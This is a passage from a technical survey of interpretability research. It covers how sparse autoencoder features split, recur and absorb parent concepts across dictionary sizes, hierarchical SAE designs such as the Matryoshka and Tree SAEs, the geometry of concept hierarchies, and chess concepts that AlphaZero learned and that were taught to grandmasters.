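Real SAEs are probably smaller than the full set of atoms and reproduce activations only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all but the $m$ most common atoms. A dictionary of $m$ features recovers every atom for which

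$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary must have close to the lowest possible error and allow exactly $K$ active features, and for any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the SAE recovers rarer atoms while keeping the common ones.

The guarantee is weak. For example, if the shares fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered many more atoms than guaranteed.

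The theory makes three predictions. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on two different datasets should share the features that are common in both. A third theorem, which allows for hierarchies, implies that a large enough SAE should have features that fire on the same inputs as each parent and each child.

The last prediction means a parent can disappear and then return. In the following example, the model represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog", with all strengths equal to 1.

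| Places in the dictionary | Learned directions, before scaling to length 1 | Sum of strengths for a cat | Does one feature fire on both animals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1.22 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1.41 | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | Yes |

With room for one feature, the SAE can't distinguish cats from dogs, and its broad feature already contains some of "cat" and "dog". With room for two, it distinguishes them but has no feature for pets in general. With room for three, it can have a general pet feature as well as one for each animal.

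### Tests on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features

To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on about 90 million texts. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Each SAE kept a fixed number of the strongest features, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

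The researchers counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and paired each feature with at most one other. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. Matching features by when they fired, rather than by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

Retraining SAEs of the same size from a different random start helps put these numbers in context. The table shows the results for Gemini.

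| Dictionary size | Matched after retraining at the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 features, a larger dictionary loses only slightly more features than retraining does. Most of the instability at that size therefore comes from chance rather than from splitting. The smallest dictionary behaves differently. Its features reappear reliably after retraining, but many disappear in larger dictionaries, as we would expect if they were mixtures. (They also had to match in eight larger dictionaries, compared with two for the 32,768-feature one.)

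For example, one feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for each topic. The topics share a word rather than a broad concept, so this split doesn't provide a broad parent concept with narrower children.

To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across collections. For principal components, the figure was usually 0% and never above 15%. Some of the collections overlapped, which probably raised the higher figures.

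For the third, they looked for features matching known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and living things. On average, the best features for both parents and children came from the two largest dictionaries. A parent feature for words beginning with "a" also disappeared and returned. The table gives the percentage of words in each group on which the best "a" feature fired.

| Words beginning with | 512 features | 2,048 features | 131,072 features |
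|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96 | 24 | 95 |
| ah | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ap | 88 | 34 | 93 |
| as | 99 | 39 | 98 |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced the parent feature. The parent returned in the last dictionary, but that dictionary allowed 128 active features, while the first two allowed only 32. When the researchers raised the limit to 128 in smaller dictionaries, the parent no longer disappeared. Its return therefore doesn't show that a larger dictionary was enough by itself, and the tight limit was probably the main cause of the splitting.

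The largest Gemini dictionary also had a lot of broad-to-fine structure within it. The researchers looked for pairs in which one feature fired on most of the inputs that activated the other, and on many more. They found 114,762 of these pairs, which formed chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. They picked these examples by hand, so the chains don't show how often the pairs make sense to people. Still, it may be better to look for parent and child features in a single large dictionary than across two dictionaries of different sizes.

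### Whether the two theories conflict

Dorrell's ideal SAE can't keep a parent with a strict child at any size, while Peng and colleagues expect a large SAE to have both. The difference comes mainly from how each theory measures sparsity. Tilting "labrador" slightly toward "dog" reduced the sum of strengths from 2 to 1.905, which lowers a penalty on that sum. But two features are still active, so the tilt doesn't help under a fixed limit on the number of active features. Only merging the two completely reduces that number, and this helps only if the SAE needs the freed place for something else.

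Under a fixed limit, separate features can fit inputs better than a merged one when strengths vary. Suppose an input is "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 0.5. A merged feature can get no closer than 0.75 of each, with a squared error of 0.125, while two separate features fit the input exactly. In the table of cats and dogs, all strengths were 1, so the third place allowed a separate "pet" feature but didn't improve the reconstruction.

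Varied strengths also explain how nine "blue square" features can be compatible with the uniqueness theorem. If blue and square always have the same strengths, one merged feature describes a blue square perfectly. If their strengths vary independently, blue squares with different ratios of blue to square lie on different rays, so one merged feature can't describe them all exactly. An SAE with a penalty and room for enough features could still give each training example its own feature, but those features wouldn't exactly fit new examples.

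The theories do differ on SAEs trained with a penalty. Anthropic's SAE with 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, had a cluster of similar directions for places in San Francisco, around a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that each of these directions contains a shared direction for the region, because the penalty was too high. But $\lambda$, the size of the penalty, doesn't appear in Dorrell's condition for pairs of features. Lowering the penalty might bring the parent feature back if the hierarchy has exceptions, but if the hierarchy is perfectly strict, the penalty would have to be removed entirely.

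A direct test would be to train SAEs of each kind on the same activations, with the same average number of active features, at increasing dictionary sizes. If Dorrell is right about strict hierarchies, the parent features in those hierarchies should return only in the SAEs with the fixed limit.

The atomic theory gives another explanation for the Einstein result. Leask and colleagues' SAEs had between 35 and 44 active features on average, even though the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. If GPT-2 needs more atoms than that for many inputs, these SAEs had to merge some of them. The Einstein feature would then show that these SAEs combine atoms, but it would not rule out a canonical set.

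However, the tests are far from finding such a set. A mixture could also persist across sizes, and nearly half of the features in the 32,768-feature Gemini dictionary had no match after retraining. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models and suggest repeating the tests on the residual streams of language models. They also consider whether different models share the same atoms. At 131,072 features, about 11,000 features (8%) fired on similar inputs in the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, with a correlation of at least 0.7. This supports some overlap between models but doesn't establish a common set.

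### Days of the week and other curved features

A model can also represent related things without arranging them in a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 whose reconstructions of the names of the days of the week form a circle. The broad concept "day of the week" covers all seven, but no further hierarchy explains why Sunday is next to Monday, so the useful description is the order of the days around the circle.

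On an evenly spaced circle, day $d$, counting from 0 to 6, has the position

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild all seven points, with at most two active at a time. Each direction would respond to several neighboring days, and rotating all three would group the days differently but rebuild the circle just as well. With seven directions, each day can have its own feature and only one needs to be active. A researcher comparing the two dictionaries might see an "early in the week" feature split into "Monday" and "Tuesday" and take it for their parent, even though a different rotation would have grouped the days differently.

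The seven separate features preserve the order of the days, but only in the angles between them. Neighboring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. Describing each feature on its own as "Monday" or "Tuesday" would leave out this order.

The weekdays give a natural place to stop dividing, but a continuous quantity that follows a curve, such as hue, may not, because every shade lies on a different ray and a larger dictionary can keep dividing them. Continuity alone doesn't cause this, since Dorrell proved that an ideal SAE needs at most two features for a quantity that varies along a straight line, one for each direction from the constant.

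Peng and colleagues argue that curved representations are compatible with atomic features. They gave the Gemini model all 366 dates, without years, and selected 12 month-related features from its largest dictionary. The strengths of these features, without their directions, reproduced a curved arrangement of the dates. The curve came from the way the strengths changed together. Eight color features did something similar for 374 colors written as computer codes.

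These examples show that a few features can preserve a curve, but not that the model uses those features rather than the curve itself. The researchers also chose the features and filtered the colors after exploring the data. Even if the features are atomic, a list of 12 months describes the calendar properly only if it includes their order, and that order isn't a parent-child relation.

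## First-letter features and dictionaries built as hierarchies

A parent feature should fire on every instance of its concept, including instances that have their own child feature. To check this, researchers need a concept whose instances nobody disputes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the first letters of words. Language models can usually identify these, even though they receive most common words as single tokens rather than as separate letters.

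### The word that "starts with S" missed

They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and an open collection of SAEs for it, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Their prompts gave the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word, then found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction.

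No SAE's letter features did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Those in SAEs with many active features missed fewer words but also fired on words that start with other letters.

In one SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

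Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for "S" over other letters far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was relying on the "S" component inside the feature for "short".

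This is feature absorption, and a small simulation shows its cause. Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE's version of the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and its direction for the rarer feature became the sum of both. As with "dog" and "labrador", this lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction.

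### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption, the researchers first find every feature that detects a given letter, since some letters have more than one (one SAE had separate features for "L" and "l"). They do this by adding features to a probe one at a time, as long as each addition raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the original probe gets right but that activate none of these features.

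For each of these words, or a sample of 200 per letter, they estimate how much switching off each SAE feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct letter. They count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

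If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words beginning with S, the S features miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the test, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 don't count, even if two features together did what the parent normally does on some of them. The measure also ignores words on which the parent fires too weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later position.

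The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of existing ones and some they trained on two other language models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Adjusting these settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

### Exceptions that a label doesn't predict

In the simulation, a correct-looking label could score well on a detection test despite this problem. The common feature is present in 25% of inputs, but the SAE's version fires on only 20%, so it misses a fifth of the instances. Suppose a judge uses the label to predict which inputs the SAE's version fires on, in a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing inputs. The judge errs only on the missed instances, which make up 5 of every 80 non-firing inputs, or about 6%, and so scores about 97% overall.

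The label "starts with S" doesn't indicate that the feature fails to activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues could find such exceptions because they knew how every word is spelled. For a concept such as deception, researchers would need a reliable set of labelled examples. With that set, they could train a linear probe, which was the better detector in this study. Without it, it would be unwise to treat a feature's failure to activate as evidence that a behavior is absent.

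### Perpendicular directions for parents and children

It would be easier to design an SAE that keeps parent features if we knew how the model itself represents parents and children. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed an answer for the vectors that a model uses to score possible next words. Steering the model from "bird" toward "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it mentions an animal. From this requirement, they derive a vector $\ell$ for each concept and prove that

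$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The step from parent to child is therefore perpendicular to the parent. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 0.8), the difference is (0, 0.8). Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and found results close to this prediction.

However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports much the same pattern where there is no hierarchy. The directions for joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular, although we might expect them to be opposite. Categories filled with random objects also passed the test, as did animal categories in a model with random, untrained output vectors.

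The main reason is a step called whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which tends to make the vectors for different words nearly perpendicular. Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors $a$ to $f$, each of length 1, and we put the first three in a meaningless group with the vector $g = (a+b+c)/3$. Then

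$$g \cdot (a - g) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

so the group passes as a parent of $a$. (The original example adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives the right direction but the wrong length for this equation.) Gemma has many more words than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02.

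Nava and Wyart repeated the test with shuffled parents as a control. Real parents gave cosines near zero, and shuffled ones gave clearly different values. This control rules out mismatched parents but not meaningless ones. In the example, the second group, $(d+e+f)/3$, has a cosine of −0.5 with $a$, so the control would also favor the first group. A parent's vector comes partly from the same words as its child's, and this overlap alone can produce the difference.

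Nava and Wyart also reproduced the near-perpendicular pattern from a model of how often words occur near each other, so the pattern needn't reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their finding that the strongest directions separate broad branches first has stronger support. Real WordNet trees fitted this finding much better than trees with shuffled labels, and the result didn't depend on whitening.

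Park and colleagues' method also covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives "Babe Ruth", a kind of "baseball player", as an example the method can't handle. For designing an SAE, the useful part of Park and colleagues' account may be its simplest claim, that a model represents a child concept as its parent plus a refinement.

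### Dictionaries that must work at every size

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss instead of the geometry. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Each must reconstruct the activations without help from the features outside it:

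$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, helps revive features that have stopped firing. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The small dictionary has room only for the first.

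| What fires on "short" | Active features | Squared error of the small dictionary | Squared error of the full dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the letter feature and the word feature | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the word feature, which has absorbed the letter | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption therefore doubles the small dictionary's error, a cost that an ordinary SAE doesn't have.

This works only if the parent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the child. The largest step, from 30,720 to 65,536 features, adds more than half of the total at once, and the loss does nothing to prevent absorption among these new features. The early features are the ones that reduce the error most, and as in the linear network, these needn't correspond to familiar broad categories.

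Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and one for female words in general.

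### Dictionaries that attach children to parents

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, made these links part of the network. Their hierarchical SAE has a main dictionary and attaches a small SAE to each of its features. If $K$ is the set of the 32 main features that fire most strongly, the reconstruction is

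$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x) \Big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of main feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ reduces the activations to 4 or 8 dimensions, the small SAE selects one of 16 or 64 child features, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back to the original number of dimensions. For example, a main feature for marriage has children for divorce and engagement.

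The loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}^{\text{main}} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,L_{\text{ortho}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The second term makes the main features useful on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE but with less weight. $L_{\text{ortho}}$ discourages the encoder for one main feature from responding to the direction of another, and $L_{\text{sparse}}$ is a small sparsity penalty. The design follows Park and colleagues in adding a refinement to the parent. However, the loss doesn't require the refinement to be perpendicular to the parent, so the design's success doesn't support the disputed part of their account.

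The Tree SAE allows more than two levels. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, divide one dictionary into layers and assign each feature either to a parent in an earlier layer or to an imaginary root. If feature $i$ has parent $p$, its strength is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Features assigned to the root can fire freely. Apart from its terms for unused features, the loss is the Matryoshka loss, with each layer completing the next larger dictionary:

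$$L = \sum_{l} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t \le l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of layer $t$. During training, the method periodically moves unused children to parents that have accumulated a large reconstruction error on the inputs where they fire.

In both designs, a child can fire only when its parent does, so it can't absorb the parent. But a feature for "short" could be in the main dictionary, or directly under the root, and fire in place of "starts with S" on that word. Only the terms that reward broad features for reconstructing the input on their own discourage this.

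### Results and costs

Each design reduced absorption compared with an ordinary SAE that keeps only the strongest features.

| | Matryoshka SAE | Hierarchical SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | GPT-2 Small, layer 5 |
| Absorption | 0.05, compared with 0.49 | Lower, and rose more slowly with size | Lower, and similar to Matryoshka |
| Reconstruction | 70% of variance, compared with 72% | Better | Better, and also better than Matryoshka |
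| Interpretability | About equal on automated scores | As good or better in displayed examples | About equal on automated scores |
| Main cost | About 50% more training time | Little extra computation | More unused features |

The Matryoshka figures are for SAEs with an average of 40 active features per token. At that level, a single feature was usually enough to detect a letter, compared with three in the ordinary SAE. Larger Matryoshka dictionaries also matched or beat smaller ones on almost all the tests, while other designs often got worse as they grew. For anyone who wants broad features, the large drop in absorption seems worth losing two percentage points of reconstruction, but that loss matters more to someone who needs to reproduce the activations accurately.

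The hierarchical SAE improved reconstruction substantially, and one version matched an ordinary SAE that took about four times as much computation. The improvement is partly due to having many more features in total, although most of the small SAEs are inactive at any moment. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of these features on average, compared with 3.1 in the ordinary SAE. The broad features depended somewhat less on the language, but more than half of them still differed. The evidence that people can interpret the features is weaker because it consists mainly of examples. Muchane and colleagues avoided general automated scores because earlier work had found them misleading.

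In the Tree SAE, moving unused child features to new parents cut the share of unused features in one layer from 8% to almost zero, but Cao and colleagues still list unused features as a limitation. They also tested the method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. It gave the best reconstruction of the methods tested but more absorption than an ordinary SAE, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee reliable parent features.

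Spelling is a convenient test, but it covers only one kind of hierarchy, and we don't know whether the same improvement holds for less clearly defined concepts. Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Why firing together doesn't make a parent and child

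Researchers often look for parents and children by checking which features fire together. For a possible parent $p$ and child $c$, Cao and colleagues call the following share activation coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ fires}}$$

If "golden retriever" never fires without "dog", the coverage is 1. But unrelated features can also have high coverage. In one Tree SAE, a feature for time fired on words such as "today" and "morning". A search by coverage found two sensible children for it, and a third that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fired only weakly on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero.

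In another Tree SAE, a feature with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens. Its direction was close to the direction in which the activations varied most. Most of the interpretable narrower features had perfect coverage with it, so coverage made it a parent of many unrelated concepts.

Chance can't explain this, since it would give a coverage of only about 20%. The Tree SAE's design may be partly responsible. If training assigns a child to a parent, the child can fire only when the parent does, so their coverage is 1 whatever the two features represent. The rule for moving unused children also favors features that fire often, because these accumulate error on more tokens. Or the feature may represent something real that nobody has named. Either way, calling it the parent doesn't help anyone understand the children.

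### A second condition

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognize the tokens on which the child fires and take its direction, $d_c^*$, as the child's true concept. They then compare it with the directions of the child and the parent, $d_c$ and $d_p$:

$$S = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

A high score requires both features to point toward the child's concept. The time feature scored much lower with the political child than with the other two. The feature that fired on a fifth of all tokens also had low similarity to the concepts of its supposed children.

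The new condition isn't enough by itself either. One child of the time feature responds to "Monday". A feature for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", was closer in direction to the child's concept than the time feature was, so it would have been the better parent by direction alone. Coverage is also needed to check that a parent is broad enough to include the child.

To compare SAEs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 possible parents from the half of each dictionary that fired more often. A pair passed if both its features were among the five closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had a considerably higher share of passing pairs than the other designs, and their built-in links did slightly better than a search based on firing. The tree guarantees perfect coverage for built-in links but doesn't guarantee that they pass the direction test, so the result is reasonable evidence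 that the tree helps, though some built-in pairs failed.

Together, the two conditions remove many false parents, but they don't establish that one concept is a kind of another. Divorce is closely related to marriage, and a marriage feature may fire on every mention of divorce. The pair could meet both conditions, although divorce isn't a kind of marriage. A real parent could also fail if five other features were closer to the child's concept, perhaps because of a shared spelling. Coverage also depends on the text researchers examine, as Dorrell found.

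Researchers train the probe on the child feature's own firings, so it can't show whether those firings match a concept people would recognize. If the child feature is a mixture of concepts, its "true concept" is also a mixture.

Both conditions also concern the SAE's features rather than how the model uses them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* distinguishes finding and steering a parent relation from the stronger test of whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. For example, after researchers change "bird" to "fish" inside a model, the model should stop implying that the creature has feathers but continue to treat it as an animal.

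## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Most of the networks described so far learned from photographs, labels or text that people made. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It had the rules but never saw a human game, so its representations did not come from human games.

In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* how Olah, a co-author of *Zoom In*, expected networks' concepts to change as the networks improve. Weak networks rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Stronger networks have clearer concepts, as InceptionV1 does compared with AlexNet. Beyond roughly human ability, the concepts would stay clear but become "quite alien". Hubinger warns that this is his interpretation of Olah's views. He also suspected that the apparent decline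 in interpretability beyond human ability would reflect the limits of human examiners, and that examiners with AI assistance might not see it.

Calling a concept "alien" could mean that people don't have it yet, or that they couldn't learn it. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, so it is a good place to look for both kinds of concept.

### Familiar concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. For each position, the network computes a probability for every possible move and predicts the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore lines of play (sequences of moves and replies) before choosing a move. During training, the network learns to predict the moves the search chooses and the results of the games.

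McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that chess players already use. They wrote each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. One function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for material (the total value of a side's pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 functions of their own.

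A separate linear probe was trained for each concept at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network served as baselines. For about the first 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, probes predicted many concepts poorly at every layer. Later in training, their accuracy typically rose quickly across the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then leveled off.

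A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the concept values. Material and space began to matter after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000 steps, and became important from about 32,000. When the researchers used only piece counts, they found that after about 128,000 steps the weights approached the piece values taught to beginners.

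Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between saved copies of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the copy from 16,000 training steps often misjudged material, the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp of it, and the one from 64,000 was better mainly at king safety.

This order looks like the way the linear network learns the strongest pattern first, because material is probably the simplest good predictor of who will win. It doesn't follow a hierarchy of concepts, since king safety isn't a kind of material.

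The results support the natural abstractions hypothesis, at least for a game where people and programs share the same goal and rules. But the probes could detect only concepts on the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues also factorized the activations without labels, much as CRAFT does for images, and most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. Those layers might contain concepts unfamiliar to people, familiar ones missing from the list, or calculations for choosing a move.

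Some familiar concepts also became harder to decode from AlphaZero's network as it improved. The match with Stockfish's formula for threats first rose and then fell, and Stockfish's formula for material became harder to decode from later layers after 100,000 training steps. A poor match can result from differences in how the two programs search. Among the largest errors of a probe for Stockfish's total score, 12 were too favorable to White, and in all 12 positions an exchange was under way in which Black could lose the queen. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through such an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to, because its search follows these exchanges to the end.

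### Concept vectors from better and worse lines of play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. Any concept that explained the different choices was therefore likely to be one that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

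For each position, the researchers took the line of play that the search rated best and compared it with a line it rated clearly lower. They assumed that the better line follows a plan and that some direction in the activations represents the idea behind the plan. To find this direction, $v$, they solved

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

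Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights in $v$ favors a concept that involves few neurons. To rule out accidental solutions, the researchers added worse lines that branched off after one move, two moves and so on. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

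A list of zeros would satisfy every inequality as written, so a working version must exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the gap must be at least 1. At one point in the lines, the better line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 1, −1), and at the next by (−1, 1, 2). Both $v = (1, 0, 1)$ and $v = (0, 1, 0)$ give a gap of 1 at both points. The method selects the second because its weights sum to 1 rather than 2.

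This is a convex optimization problem, so a search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. But each solution describes a difference between particular lines of play, and that difference might matter in only one position. The researchers therefore needed ways to discard most of their candidates.

### Tests of teachability and novelty

To test whether a concept was useful in other positions, the researchers collected more examples in which the same $v$ separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. They tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these examples. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest.

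This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For concepts that passed, 50 rounds of practice on a small set of examples improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training did.

Other student networks practiced on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved less on the concept's examples, which suggests that those examples have something in common. But the students that practiced on the concept's examples also improved more on random positions. The examples may have been better training material for chess in general, so success on them doesn't establish that the student learned one specific idea. The student also shared AlphaZero's architecture and early training, an advantage that a person wouldn't have.

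The novelty test compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in the activations. For a concept vector, the novelty score is

$$\text{novelty} = E_{\text{human}}(k) - E_{\text{AZ}}(k)$$

where $E(k)$ is the error that remains after rebuilding the vector as well as possible from $k$ patterns of one set. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every $k$ tested. This removed a further 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, then, about 17 passed both tests.

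The score measures whether an idea appears in human games, so a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to carry out could count as new. The test may also be biased toward AlphaZero's patterns because the concept vectors came from its games.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers turned examples of the surviving concepts into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. According to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, one was Kramnik, who had examined AlphaZero's play for the earlier study.

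Each player received three or four concepts, different from those of the other players, and went through three phases with about four puzzles per concept in each. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

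| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The players called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". Even after seeing a solution, one player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

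In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, a sacrifice that would lose if Black's king were not weakened.

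In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the last.

### Reasons for the improvement

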